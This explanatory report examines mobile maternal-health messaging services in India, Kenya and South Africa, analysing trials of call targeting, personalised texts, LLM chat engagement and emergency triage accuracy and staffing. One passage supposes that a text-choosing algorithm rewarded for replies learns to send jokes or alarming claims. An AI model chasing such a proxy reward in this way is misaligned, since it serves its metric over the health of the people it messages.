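The non-profit ARMMAN runs mMitra, which sends women a recorded message of a minute or two each week through pregnancy and the baby's first year. ARMMAN counts a woman as engaged in a week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. It has tried to slow the loss of listeners by having health workers phone women to encourage them and sort out problems, but they can call only a few hundred a week out of many thousands.

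*Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes an earlier project that trained models on the call records of more than 300,000 women to predict long-term engagement. Such predictions can identify the women most likely to stop listening, but phoning them helps only if the call can change what they do. Some may have lost their phones or decided against the service.

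A restless bandit model is meant to estimate the benefit of the call instead. The name comes from "one-armed bandits", or slot machines. Each woman is represented as a machine, and phoning her as a pull of the lever. "Restless" means that women can start or stop listening whether or not anybody phones them. For each woman, the software estimates the probability that she will listen next week in four cases, depending on whether she is listening now and whether she gets a call.

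A hypothetical example of two women shows why the long run matters. Asha is listening now, and her chance of listening next week is 60% without a call and 85% with one. Once she stops, she has a 10% chance of starting again each week. Meena has stopped listening, and her chance of returning next week is 10% without a call and 30% with one. Once she returns, she has a 95% chance of continuing each week.

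A call to Asha has a larger immediate effect than a call to Meena, 25 points compared with 20. But the effect on Asha halves every week, so the call adds only about half a week of listening in total. The effect on Meena shrinks by 15% a week and adds about 1.3 weeks, so ARMMAN should phone Meena.

The software does a more general version of this calculation. For each woman, it computes a Whittle index, which is the smallest reward for not phoning her that would make not phoning as good a choice as phoning. Staff then call the women with the highest indexes. Because few women had ever received a call, the first version grouped past users with similar listening patterns and used each group's averages.

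Mate, Madaan and colleagues tested this with 23,003 women over seven weeks in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021). One group got about 225 calls a week, with the algorithm choosing whom to call. Another got the same number in rotation, and a third got no extra calls. Verma and colleagues describe a later trial with 9,000 women. It compared the standard way of training the model, which rewards accurate predictions, with "decision-focused" training, which rewards choosing the right women to call. The table shows how much each method reduced the loss of listening, added up over the weeks.

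| Trial | How staff chose whom to call | Reduction in lost listening, compared with no extra calls |
|---|---|---|
| 23,003 women | In rotation | 5% (p = 0.74) |
| 23,003 women | Restless bandit | 32% (p = 0.044) |
| 9,000 women | Restless bandit, standard training | 10% |
| 9,000 women | Restless bandit, decision-focused training | 31% |

The first trial's direct comparison between the algorithm and rotation was less certain (p = 0.098). Still, the results suggest that choosing well matters, since the rotation group got just as many calls with almost no detectable benefit.

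The 31% reduction in the 9,000-woman trial amounted to only 560 extra weeks of listening among 3,000 women, or less than a fifth of a week each. Staff had up to 1,800 calls to make, about three for each extra week of listening. That may be a good use of staff who would be making calls anyway, but it doesn't come close to stopping the decline.

In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) then asked whether the calls changed what women did. They randomly divided 34,453 women into two groups, had staff phone selected women in one group, and later surveyed some women from each. Of those who had received a call, 28% said they were taking iron after the birth, compared with 23% of similar women in the control group. For calcium, the figures were 31% and 24%.

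The paper calls these gains statistically significant, but the p-value for iron was 0.098, and neither supplement result would stay significant after a strict correction for the survey's 23 questions. The comparison also left out women in the intervention group who hadn't answered the health worker's call, while the control group had no such filter. The women were matched on their Whittle scores, and everyone surveyed had answered the survey call, but this removes only part of the problem.

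A third result that Verma and colleagues highlight, better knowledge of the baby's birth weight, adds to the doubt. The scores were 84% and 77%, but the answers counted as correct were "2.5" and "more than 2.5", and 2.5 kilograms is the usual threshold for low birth weight. The higher score therefore seems to mean that fewer babies were born small. One phone call is unlikely to have prevented seven small births in every 100, so the two groups may have differed in other ways before anyone phoned them.

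### Choosing the next text

Software can also use reinforcement learning to choose which messages to send. It tries different messages, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually sends more of those that earned the highest rewards when sent to similar people in similar circumstances.

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports the REINFORCE trial, which tested this in Boston with 60 people whose type 2 diabetes was poorly controlled. Everyone got electronic pill bottles. For six months, 29 also got a daily text, and the other 31 got no texts about taking their medicine.

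Each day, the bottles sent the share of the previous day's doses that the patient had taken, which the software used as its reward. The software then chose the features of the next text, which could stress the benefits of taking the tablets or the dangers of not taking them, report how many days the patient had taken them that week, mention loved ones, give information instead of a reminder, or ask a question. A program then picked a matching text at random from 128 that the researchers had written in advance.

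Patients who got texts took 74% of their doses, compared with 68% in the control group. Results varied so much within both groups that this gap could easily be due to chance. After adjustment for differences between the groups at the start, the gap grew to 13.6 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 27.1. The finding needs repeating because the trial was small and the effect depended so much on adjustment.

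Even if the effect is real, the algorithm may have contributed nothing to it. Lauffenburger and colleagues chose not to include a group that got ordinary texts, so their trial can't separate the benefit of personalising messages from the benefit of getting any. StayWell, the Californian mental health trial, made that comparison in a much larger group and found that texts chosen by an algorithm had no advantage over texts chosen at random. Lauffenburger and colleagues cite a trial in which adaptive texts led to more physical activity than standard weekly ones, but it had only 27 patients.

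The software moved from warnings towards positive messages. Patients took 91% of their doses on days when the text reported their recent record of taking their tablets, and between 76% and 81% on days when it had one of the other features. But the software decided who got which text, so patients who were already taking their tablets may have received more of those reports. The main result is an average over six months, so it doesn't show whether the benefit was shrinking by the end, as it did in the Nudge trial.

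The bigger obstacle on basic phones is finding a suitable reward for the algorithm. REINFORCE's pill bottles sent their data through an app on the patient's smartphone, but an SMS service can usually detect only whether a text arrived and whether the user replied. An algorithm rewarded for replies will learn to send the texts that get them. These could be questions, jokes or alarming claims, and may not be the texts that get people to take their tablets.

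### More messages from the same few users

The best evidence on LLMs comes from the Indian WhatsApp service that hosts the MATRI assistant. From 27 February 2026, the service randomly assigned new users to the LLM or to its existing question-answering system, which tries to recognise what the user is asking about. *MATRI* reports on the first 14 days for about 15,000 users in each group. The team counted only substantive messages, not greetings, menu choices or bare acknowledgements.

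| First 14 days | LLM | Existing system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive messages per assigned user | 1.14 | 0.73 | 1.57 |
| Sent at least one | 21.4% | 20.2% | 1.06 |
| Sent more than five | 6.4% | 3.6% | 1.76 |
| Wrote on two or more days | 8.7% | 7.4% | 1.18 |

The first row shows the main result, an intention-to-treat comparison. Almost 79% of the people offered the LLM sent no substantive messages, and the increase came mainly from longer exchanges among the minority who did.

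Users of the LLM sent more messages, and about two-thirds of the messages in each group were about maternal health, so they also asked more health questions. They sent an average of 0.38 messages each about a specific symptom, compared with 0.24 among users of the existing system. This makes it more important that the LLM recognises an emergency when someone describes one.

The last row is the most relevant to fading, because someone can send six messages in one evening and never return. With the LLM, about 13 more users in every 1,000 came back on a second day. That is worth having across a large service, but it is much less impressive than 1.57 times as many messages.

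Fourteen days is also a very short time in a pregnancy. If the LLM group started by sending 1.57 times as many messages as the other group, but its activity fell 7% a week while the other group's fell 5%, it would still be sending 1.5 times as many after two weeks. After six months, it would be sending about a tenth fewer. A two-week comparison could easily miss such a small difference in the rate of loss, which can outweigh a large initial difference over several months.

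There is some evidence against such a rapid reversal. Over 30 days, the LLM group sent 1.61 times as many messages, so its lead had not begun to shrink. This makes it less likely that users were only trying out something new, but it doesn't show what happens by month six, when many of the women will have given birth and will have different questions or none.

Silence doesn't always mean the service has failed, either. The service also sends scheduled pregnancy advice, and some of the 79% may have been reading it. A woman whose only question got a clear answer has no reason to write again, though a confusing answer might have led her to write three more times. *User Engagement Among Diverse Adults* describes a US diabetes service that let people choose fewer texts after six months. Some of its users would then have looked less active even though they were getting what they had asked for.

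### Whether more messages mean better health

Kastrau and colleagues' trial comes closest to testing this. It randomly assigned 9,733 South African women, all with phones that could run WhatsApp, to four versions of MomConnect. Two of these covered the same health topics, one by WhatsApp and one by SMS. Women could open answers to common questions by sending a number in the WhatsApp version, but had to dial a USSD code in the SMS version. The SMS group sent on average 67 fewer messages.

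That large gap in activity had little visible effect on care. The two groups did not differ significantly in antenatal visits, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than five percentage points in the share of women who made at least eight visits. Vaccination rates at six weeks were also similar. The SMS group scored 0.13 SD lower on knowledge, a small difference but larger than the gain from PROMPTS in Kenya. It also scored 0.07 SD lower on healthy behaviour, which could be due to chance.

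Another version added a menu of extra topics to the WhatsApp messages. Women in this group sent about six more messages than women in the standard group, but their babies' full vaccination rate was three percentage points below the standard group's 91%. The difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests, and there is no obvious reason why a menu would discourage vaccination. Kastrau and colleagues still advised against making the menu version the default because of this result.

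The trial is a limited guide to LLMs. Many of the 67 extra messages were probably menu choices, which take much less effort than describing a symptom. Only 64% of the women answered the final survey, and they reported their own visits, though most read their baby's vaccinations from a card. Every group got some version of MomConnect, so the trial compared good access to information with slightly better access.

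Even so, it is a strong reason not to treat message counts as a measure of health. Mobile WACh NEO is another reason, since nearly all the women wrote to the nurses without a clear gain in health. The MATRI team describes its own findings as behavioural rather than clinical, and has ethical approval for a separate trial. To show that the LLM improves health, that trial would have to follow everyone offered the LLM, including the four in five who may never message it, long enough to see whether they get care when they need it.

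## Recognising an emergency in a short message

Women who got MATRI's LLM described more symptoms than women who got the older system, so the software had more chances to miss a dangerous one. Of the two best-documented recent systems, one missed about one in nine emergencies on its own test set and the other missed about one in five. The developers included more emergencies in those test sets than a service normally receives, and nobody knows how many either system misses in daily use.

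### What a short message leaves out

*Detecting Urgency in Multilingual Medical SMS in Kenya* (Ngao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that three in ten of the women's texts in Mobile WACh NEO and its pilot were under ten characters long. One woman wrote only "yeah". Her text was urgent because the nurse had just asked whether she still had a headache, and a headache that won't go away in pregnancy can be a sign of dangerously high blood pressure. Software that reads one message at a time cannot detect that this reply is urgent.

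A short message about fever can leave out a fact that determines how urgent it is, such as the child's age. Suppose a mother writes "baby has fever since last night". A ten-day-old should go to hospital at once, because an infection can overwhelm a newborn within hours and fever may be the only early sign. If the "baby" is three years old, drinking and playing, the fever will usually pass at home.

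Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, use the same example. They work for or with Noora Health, a non-profit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp. Noora's clinicians have written down many similar distinctions:

| Symptom in the message | Usually not an emergency | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
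| Fever in a child | Older child | Newborn |
| Baby moving less in the womb | First three months of pregnancy | Later in pregnancy |
| Burning when passing urine, in pregnancy | No fever | Fever |
| Swollen leg after the birth | No other symptom | Chest pain or trouble breathing |

A service that registers women during pregnancy can often work out a woman's stage of pregnancy from the due date on file if her message doesn't mention it. This gives the service an advantage over a general chatbot, but only while the record is accurate.

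Wording also makes emergencies harder to recognise. Many users write code-mixed text, which blends languages, or romanised text, which spells a language in Latin letters instead of its own script. For example, "Bachcha move nahi kar raha" ("the baby is not moving") is a Hindi sentence written in Latin letters with an English verb. Noora's clinicians have listed 745 phrasings for 184 symptoms, but patients will keep using new ones.

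Clinicians don't always agree on how to classify a message. Two of Noora's clinicians independently labelled 769 real messages and agreed on 83% of them. Services also define emergencies differently. Reduced fetal movement late in pregnancy is an emergency under Noora's rules, but MATRI's rules call for same-day care. An error rate therefore measures how well software follows one organisation's protocol, and rates from different services are only roughly comparable.

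### What people don't think to mention

Longer messages would not solve the problem, because people often don't know which details matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written descriptions of medical problems. Participants chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they suspected. Three groups consulted an LLM, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches and health websites.

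When given the full descriptions, the LLMs named a relevant condition 95% of the time. When participants described the problem themselves, the LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Participants then overlooked or rejected many of the correct suggestions. No LLM group named a relevant condition in more than 34.5% of its answers, and the control group did better. No LLM group chose the level of care more accurately than the control group.

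Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message left out important details, and in 9 of those 16 the participant never added any more symptoms. All the participants had the full description in front of them and could write as much as they liked. A frightened mother with a keypad phone may leave out more, although she can look at her baby again, while the participants had only a written scenario.

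The models tested, in autumn 2024, were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and much stronger ones exist now. More medical knowledge would not have helped much, since the models could already identify the conditions. A newer model might get more information from people by asking better questions.

Relatives who write on a patient's behalf can also mislead the software. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health recommended care within a day or two, rather than a visit to an emergency department, for more than half of true emergencies. When friends or family had played down the symptoms in borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change, mostly becoming less urgent.

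### The price of a follow-up question

Noora trains its nurses to ask for missing details, but its triage software doesn't ask for them. LLMs can ask, but not reliably. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, on messages from patients. When a case lacked the information needed to judge it, the models often recommended non-urgent care anyway.

*PSEBench* (2026) found that recent Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 models behaved better, typically asking one question when a fact was missing, while the specialised medical models almost never asked. But its cases were reports of safety incidents, where the missing fact belonged in a known field, and a blank field is probably easier to notice than a symptom nobody has mentioned.

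Over SMS, each question also takes time. If the service asks one before giving advice, three texts have to arrive instead of one: the question, the woman's answer and the advice. In the Ugandan service, about 85% of texts arrived within an hour. If each of the three texts independently had that chance, all three would each arrive within an hour only about 61% of the time, and the woman would also need time to see and answer the question.

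Some people never answer a follow-up question. Of the South African HIV patients asked about a missed appointment, only about a fifth replied. A mother who has just written about her baby is much more likely to reply, but she may be out of credit or already on her way to a clinic. Suppose 100 mothers report a fever without giving the child's age, 30 of the children are newborns, and seven in ten mothers reply when asked the age. Nine mothers of newborns with a fever would then get no advice.

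A service can avoid most of this by putting the safe instruction in the same text as the question: "If your baby is under 2 months old, go to hospital now. If older, reply with the age." That is 85 characters, well within one English SMS. This works when the answer depends on a single fact that the mother knows, but a vague message such as "I am not feeling well" has too many possible explanations to cover this way.

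### Sorting SMS in Kenya before LLMs

The first attempt to find urgent messages in Mobile WACh NEO shows how hard the task was for earlier software. Two nurses labelled 11,129 texts by how soon someone should reply, and judged that 21% needed a reply within two hours. Ngao and colleagues trained several models on these labels, including multilingual BERT, a small language model from 2018.

The study set two standards for clinical usefulness. Software that decided which texts could wait had to set aside at least 30% of them while catching 95% of the urgent ones. Software that moved texts to the front of the queue had to flag at least 10% of all texts, and 95% of its flags had to be correct. The best model met neither standard. It caught 45% of the urgent texts, and half of the texts it flagged were not urgent.

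Without context, multilingual BERT caught 34% of urgent texts. Adding the nurse's previous message raised this to 38%, and further training on the trial's own texts raised it to 45%. In a later pilot with 80 women, the same research group tested software that highlighted urgent texts for nurses. The registry entry, University of Washington's *Leveraging Interactive Text Messaging to Monitor and Support Maternal Health in Kenya*, lists the pilot as completed but gives no results on whether nurses replied faster.

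PROMPTS had far more data. In *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya* (2023), Zhang, Guo and colleagues describe TRIM-AI, which PROMPTS began using in June 2022. They took a language model trained on about 100 languages and trained it further on some 940,000 of the service's texts so that it could process mixed Swahili and English. They then trained it to sort texts into 58 intents, such as "bleeding" or "back pain", using about 108,000 examples that helpdesk staff had labelled.

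For each new text, TRIM-AI estimates a probability for every intent. Experts have given each intent a risk score, and the software combines the two:

urgency = sum over all intents of (probability of the intent × its risk score)

The helpdesk can then deal with the highest scores first. However, averaging can rank a possible emergency below a minor complaint. In an invented example, TRIM-AI gives a text a 90% chance of being about back pain, with a risk of 2 out of 10, and a 10% chance of being about bleeding, with a risk of 10. The text's urgency score is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10, or 2.8. A text that is certainly about an ordinary headache, with a risk of 3, would rank higher, although a nurse might prefer to check the possible bleeding first.

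In the 2022 pilot, when the software gave an intent a probability above 75%, it also sent a standard reply, which varied only by whether the woman had given birth. The service then asked whether this had answered her question. The software closed the case if she wrote "Yes" and alerted the helpdesk if she wrote anything else or didn't reply. Following up when a woman doesn't reply is a sensible precaution that few of the other services take.

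A woman's "Yes" to a reply is weak evidence that the reply was safe, though. Zhang and colleagues compared TRIM-AI with the service's previous software on 5,323 texts and found that women more often said "Yes" to TRIM-AI's replies, including those on jaundice in babies. But a woman with a headache and blurred vision might be satisfied with friendly advice about headaches, and her "Yes" would take her out of the queue.

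The main result, a weighted F1 score of 0.774, doesn't show how many messages from women who were bleeding ended up in the wrong category. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and the weighted version averages it over all 58 intents, so common routine questions count for more than rare emergencies.

Accuracy can be even more misleading. Reach Digital Health's *The Power of Dialogue* reports that MomConnect's question-answering software detects urgency with 85% accuracy. The software had handled more than 880,000 questions, about 100,000 of which were urgent and needed staff. If 11% of questions are urgent, software that never flagged anything would be 89% accurate. MomConnect's software is surely more useful than that, but the accuracy figure doesn't show it.

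### How romanised text changes the errors

LLMs read mixed languages much better than these older models did, but spelling still affects their judgement. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 3,153 real messages sent to an Indian maternal health organisation in English, five Indian languages and Nepali. The models labelled each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or lacking enough information. Of the Hindi messages, 83% were romanised, though developers might treat romanised text as an unusual case.

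Romanised text lowered the weighted F1 score by 1 to 8 points on average for the best models, and by up to 24 points for one model in Nepali. To check whether the spelling was responsible, Khullar and colleagues also translated 453 test questions into each language in both scripts. The romanised versions still scored about 5 points lower with identical content.

The share of emergencies caught barely changed, although the 24-point figure is easy to misread as a fall in that share. The table shows how the four best models handled true emergencies, on average.

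| Label given to a true emergency | English | Native script | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 68% | 67% | 65% |
| Not enough information | 16% | 12% | 19% |
| Non-emergency | 16% | 21% | 15% |

The models were less likely to label an emergency safe when the message was romanised, and more likely to label it unclear. If a nurse reads every unclear message, the service is therefore slightly less likely to miss a romanised emergency than one in native script. But if unclear messages get a general reply, about a third of emergencies go unflagged in either script. Most of the drop in score with romanised text came from routine questions, which the models wrongly labelled unclear twice as often as in native script.

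The proposed fix adds a second prompt for unclear messages. The model first labels every message directly, and any "emergency" or "non-emergency" label is final. If the label is "not enough information", the model is prompted to rewrite the message in the language's native script, reason step by step and choose again. For romanised text, this raised the share of emergencies caught from 64% to 69% with GPT-4o and from 64% to 72% with the open model Qwen3-80B.

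Rewriting every message worked much less well, and with GPT-4o the share of romanised emergencies caught fell to 52%. The selective version also takes less processing, since only 16% to 24% of messages need the second step. But it still leaves more than a quarter of emergencies unflagged, because it can't catch those the model initially classified as safe with high confidence.

The tests included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4, all of which have successors. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but a service would need to test them on its own users' messages to find out.

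### TRACE: the LLM reads and clinicians' rules decide

Noora first gave an LLM a list of danger signs and asked it to decide whether each message was an emergency. Nurses could correct the answers, but nobody could tell why the model had gone wrong without reading its reasoning one message at a time. In June 2026, Noora replaced it with TRACE, which splits the job in two:

1. An LLM translates the message into English.
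2. An LLM picks out the symptoms, using the clinicians' list of phrasings, along with any clue to the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age.
3. A fixed set of rules combines these with the patient's record and labels the message an emergency or not.
4. A nurse sees the label and can overrule it.

Of the 231 rules the clinicians wrote, 141 apply to a single symptom, such as a seizure, and 90 need a second symptom or a particular context. The software never sends messages to patients. Jagga and colleagues compared it with the old system on 427 messages, of which 147 were emergencies. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

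| System | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM with a list of danger signs (old system) | 83 | 64 | 44 |
| LLM with the clinicians' rules in its prompt | 123 | 24 | 87 |
| TRACE | 119 | 28 | 73 |

Recall rose from 0.565 to 0.810. The rules produced this gain, since an LLM that simply read them did about as well as TRACE (middle row). Splitting the job made errors easier to find and fix but did not measurably improve the software's accuracy.

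The gain also needs careful interpretation, because the clinicians who labelled the test messages followed the protocol that the rules express. The old system had to infer that protocol, so some of its "misses" may have been defensible medical judgements that differed from Noora's.

Finding the source of each TRACE error matters because different errors need different fixes. A pregnant woman wrote that her blood pressure was 167, and the LLM correctly recorded severe hypertension. But TRACE didn't flag the message, because the rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk and her record listed her under general health. Clinicians can correct this error by widening the rule. In another case, a woman asked what to do if an unborn baby had swelling on its lungs, and the LLM recorded that she herself had trouble breathing. Correcting that error requires changing how the LLM reads messages.

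Clinicians have added 48 rules since TRACE went live, without repeating the full evaluation each time. This saves time, and a rule that adds a type of emergency can't stop other rules from catching theirs. But it can cause many false alarms if it covers a common complaint. One existing rule flagged any prolonged bleeding after birth, including one case that the clinicians did not consider an emergency.

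Asking the LLM to look for the patient's stage or the baby's age did not change recall, which stayed at 0.810. This is probably because few messages contained such details and Noora's records already supplied many of them. A service without records might not get the same result.

TRACE also depends on its translations. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, warn that a translation can read well and still change how urgent a message sounds. In their tests, people judged the urgency of the same emergency scenario consistently across languages, but a small Llama 3.2 model gave it labels ranging from "not urgent" to "critical". TRACE uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is larger and probably more consistent, though no longer Google's newest model.

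### MATRI: checks before and after the reply

MATRI answers users directly, so no nurse can correct a wrong label before the user sees the reply. It has two chances to stop an ordinary answer to an emergency message.

First, before the LLM writes anything, software works out whether the message concerns pregnancy, the weeks after birth or a newborn. It uses the platform's records if they exist and otherwise looks for words such as "trimester" or "since delivery". If it finds nothing, it assumes pregnancy, which could be a serious mistake if someone texts only "fever since last night" about a newborn.

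It then searches for phrases such as "heavy bleeding" or "can't breathe". To avoid false alarms from messages like "no heavy bleeding", it ignores a phrase if a word such as "no" or "not" appears in the 50 characters before it. This rule would also exclude "I could not sleep, heavy bleeding".

A second method can catch some of these. Software compares the meaning of the message's English translation with 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms. A similarity score above 0.50 triggers emergency advice, and a lower score that is still above 0.30 triggers advice to get care the same day. In either case, the user gets a message that experts wrote in advance.

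If the first check finds nothing, the LLM drafts an answer from Indian health guidelines. The second check then examines the draft. If the draft suggests the user may be at risk, the software sends one of the experts' messages instead.

The MATRI team tested this on 150 invented patients, each with three messages, one in English, one in Hindi and one in Assamese. Of the 450 messages, 270 described someone who needed care urgently, and MATRI escalated 239 of them, a recall of 88.5%. It caught 131 of 135 immediate emergencies (97%) but only 108 of 135 cases that needed care the same day (80%).

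The 97% slightly overstates MATRI's performance, because 14 of those 131 women would have been told to get care that day, not immediately. MATRI gave the right advice in 117 of the 135 immediate emergencies, or 87%. A woman who is bleeding heavily at nine in the evening might make a very different decision if she is told to get care "today" rather than "now".

The later check produced 160 of the 263 escalations, so the LLM's draft often picked up a danger that the earlier check's fixed phrases and similarity scores had missed. This is a good reason to have both checks, but it also means that MATRI's safety depends heavily on which LLM writes the draft. The offline experiments used GPT-4-Turbo, while the live pilot started with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models could do better, but the published recall doesn't automatically apply to them.

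Testing with invented patients is another weakness. When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with LLMs playing patients, the LLMs did better than the humans, and their results hardly predicted which scenarios people would struggle with. MATRI's test messages came from complete patient profiles, so they may mention the decisive symptom more often than real women's messages do.

### What happens when emergencies are rare

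MATRI's precision in the test was 91%, meaning that 24 of its 263 escalations were false alarms. But 60% of the test messages described someone who needed urgent care, whereas in a real service most people ask about food, sleep or their next appointment.

Recall and the false-alarm rate should stay roughly the same when the mix of messages changes, as long as the messages of each kind are similar. Precision does not. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are emergencies. MATRI would catch 88.5% of them, or about 44, and miss 6. It would also wrongly flag 13.3% of the other 950, or about 127. Its precision would be:

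44 ÷ (44 + 127) = 26%

| Emergencies per 1,000 messages | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (as in the test) | 531 | 69 | 53 | 91% |
| 200 | 177 | 23 | 107 | 62% |
| 50 | 44 | 6 | 127 | 26% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 132 | 6% |

The software is equally good in every row. With 50 emergencies per 1,000 messages, there would be almost three false alarms for every true one. In a service like Noora's, each false alarm takes a nurse a few minutes. MATRI would respond to a false alarm by advising a healthy woman to seek urgent care, and after one wasted trip she may ignore the next warning.

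Real messages suggest that 26% is too pessimistic. MATRI sent expert-written messages in response to 17 of 781 real questions from the Indian service, and only four of those messages were emergency warnings. A false-alarm rate of 13.3% would have produced about 100 false warnings. The test's non-emergencies were probably designed to be difficult, whereas many real questions are obviously harmless.

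Three experts judged 15 of the 17 decisions correct, including all four emergency warnings. This result is encouraging about false alarms, but it doesn't show how many emergencies MATRI missed. The experts reviewed every case in which it had sent one of these messages, but a missed emergency would be among the other 764.

### Why nurses' corrections understate the misses

TRACE has the largest record of live use. By the time of the paper, it had sorted 152,421 questions and flagged 28,535 of them, or 18.7%. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms and did not report more missed emergencies than before.

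Both figures look better than the test results. Clinicians judged 38% of TRACE's flags wrong in the test, more than twice the share that nurses marked wrong in practice. The test messages seem to have been harder than usual. TRACE wrongly flagged 26% of the non-emergencies in the test, but in live use it flagged only 18.7% of all messages, counting both correct and incorrect flags. Busy nurses may also have left some false alarms uncorrected, so Jagga and colleagues treat the nurses' corrections as a rough signal and plan to check them.

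Missed emergencies are harder to count than false alarms. A nurse looks closely at a flagged message, so she has a good chance of noticing if the flag is wrong. An unflagged message arrives among thousands of routine questions, and to report a missed emergency she has to spot the danger herself, disagree with the software and take the time to report it.

Suppose 100 women with emergencies write in, and TRACE flags 81 of them. If nurses notice and report 5 of the other 19, the records will contain 86 emergencies, and the software's recall will appear to be 94% (81 of 86) instead of 81%. If nurses became less watchful because they trusted the software more, they would report fewer misses and its apparent recall would rise further.

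TRACE's own results hint at this problem. In the test, TRACE missed fewer than half as many emergencies as the old system. If nurses reported misses reliably, the number of reports should have fallen sharply after June. The paper says only that it did not increase, which is compatible with a large fall, no change or poor reporting.

If TRACE caught 81% of emergencies in live use, and between 62% and 82% of its flags were right, it missed roughly 4,000 to 5,500 emergencies. Noora's nurses also handle the unflagged questions, so many of these women probably still got the right advice, perhaps after a longer wait. In PROMPTS, about 86% of messages get automated guidance, according to Vatsa and colleagues, so a missed emergency may never reach anyone who could recognise it.

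The direct way to measure missed emergencies is to have clinicians label a random sample of unflagged messages, but the sample must be large. At MATRI's test rates, with 50 emergencies per 1,000 messages, fewer than 1% of unflagged messages would be emergencies. A clinician who read 500 of them would find three or four, too few for a useful estimate. Reading 5,000 would turn up about 35.

A service can also look for missed emergencies by starting with users who had one. PROMPTS already asks women about their care, so it could ask those who had a serious complication whether they had texted about it first, then check how the software labelled those texts. This would leave out women who died or stopped answering, but it would find some of the most serious misses without anyone having to read thousands of routine questions about diet.

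## From a flagged message to care: staffing, check-ins and hand-offs

A correctly flagged message helps only if somebody acts on it in time. PROMPTS, the Kenyan maternity service, has 18 nurses for about 1,050 urgent flags a day, which looks manageable normally but leaves little spare capacity for a surge. Other services text patients first to ask how they are. These check-ins can replace many clinic visits, but the main evidence that they save lives comes from a non-randomised study.

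### Eighteen nurses for a thousand flags a day

Vatsa and colleagues report that during its trial in 2021 and 2022, PROMPTS sent automated guidance in about 86% of cases and passed the rest to trained staff, who covered the helpdesk day and night. They also say that staff responded to high-priority cases within a minute, but this comes from their description of the service, not from the trial's results. It probably refers to a first reply, because a nurse needs longer than a minute to find out how heavily a woman is bleeding and how she can get to hospital.

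By September 2026, the service was receiving 15,000 questions a day and flagging 7% of them as urgent. The nurses who handle these flags also audit the automated answers, according to NPR. If each of the 18 nurses works five eight-hour shifts a week, about 13 are on duty on any given day. Each would handle about 80 of the day's 1,050 flags, which leaves about six minutes per flag if they do nothing else.

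Some flags are false alarms that a nurse can clear in a minute, while others need a long phone call. If the average is four minutes, flags take 70 of the 104 nurse-hours available each day, and the remaining hours have to cover breaks, audits and routine questions the software can't answer.

Flagging more messages to catch more emergencies is therefore expensive. If PROMPTS flagged 10% of messages instead of 7%, the flags would take 100 of the 104 hours. Software can answer three times as many routine questions at little extra cost, but nursing time rises in proportion to the number of flags.

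Flagged messages could surge. Laura Down, a spokesperson for Jacaranda Health, told NPR that more mothers seem to report headaches, swelling and dehydration during extreme heat. Some of these symptoms are also danger signs, so the software can't ignore them on hot days. If flags doubled for a day, handling them would take 140 nurse-hours, and more than 500 would still be waiting when the day ended.

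Nights are difficult for a different reason. Suppose a tenth of the flags arrive between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., or about 13 an hour. The figures in the table come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that flags arrive at random and that some take much longer than the four-minute average.

| Nurses on duty | Share of flags that have to wait | Average wait for those that do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 32 minutes |
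| 2 | 27% | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 7% | 2 minutes |

One nurse could just about handle the work, but a few long calls would delay everyone still waiting. A service that normally has two nurses on at night therefore needs a replacement when one is ill. It also needs to rank flagged messages by urgency, so that a woman who is bleeding doesn't wait behind one with a mild headache.

It is less clear how closely staff check the automated answers. Gavi's *PROMPTS* (2024), a case study by the international vaccine alliance, describes a team of nurses, clinical officers and general agents who reviewed every reply the software suggested before it went out. This is hard to reconcile with 86% of guidance being automated, unless "automated" meant that software chose the reply and a person approved it. If 18 nurses approved every reply at today's volume, they would have about 25 seconds for each and no time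 to phone anyone. They presumably check only a sample, unless other staff share the work.

PROMPTS cost an average of 74 US cents per mother to run, according to Gavi, with county governments paying about 15% and donors the rest. But it was then handling about 5,000 questions a day, a third of its current volume, and NPR notes that its nurses add to the cost.

Gavi also reports that 90% of the high-risk mothers flagged by PROMPTS get care at a hospital. It attributes the figure to an unnamed randomised trial and gives no comparison with similar women who weren't phoned. Some of the mothers would have gone to hospital anyway, and the figure may leave out those the nurses couldn't reach. The trial by Vatsa and colleagues found no clear effect on seeking care for danger signs, so the 90% figure is weak evidence that the calls changed what women did.

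The Mobile WACh NEO trial made the opposite trade-off. It had far more nurses for its size than PROMPTS, which has about one for every 39,000 people who use it in a year. But the trial's nurses worked only business hours, which left most of the week uncovered even though newborns can get ill at any time. A mother who wrote on Friday evening could wait more than 60 hours for an answer.

### Asking first and calling quickly

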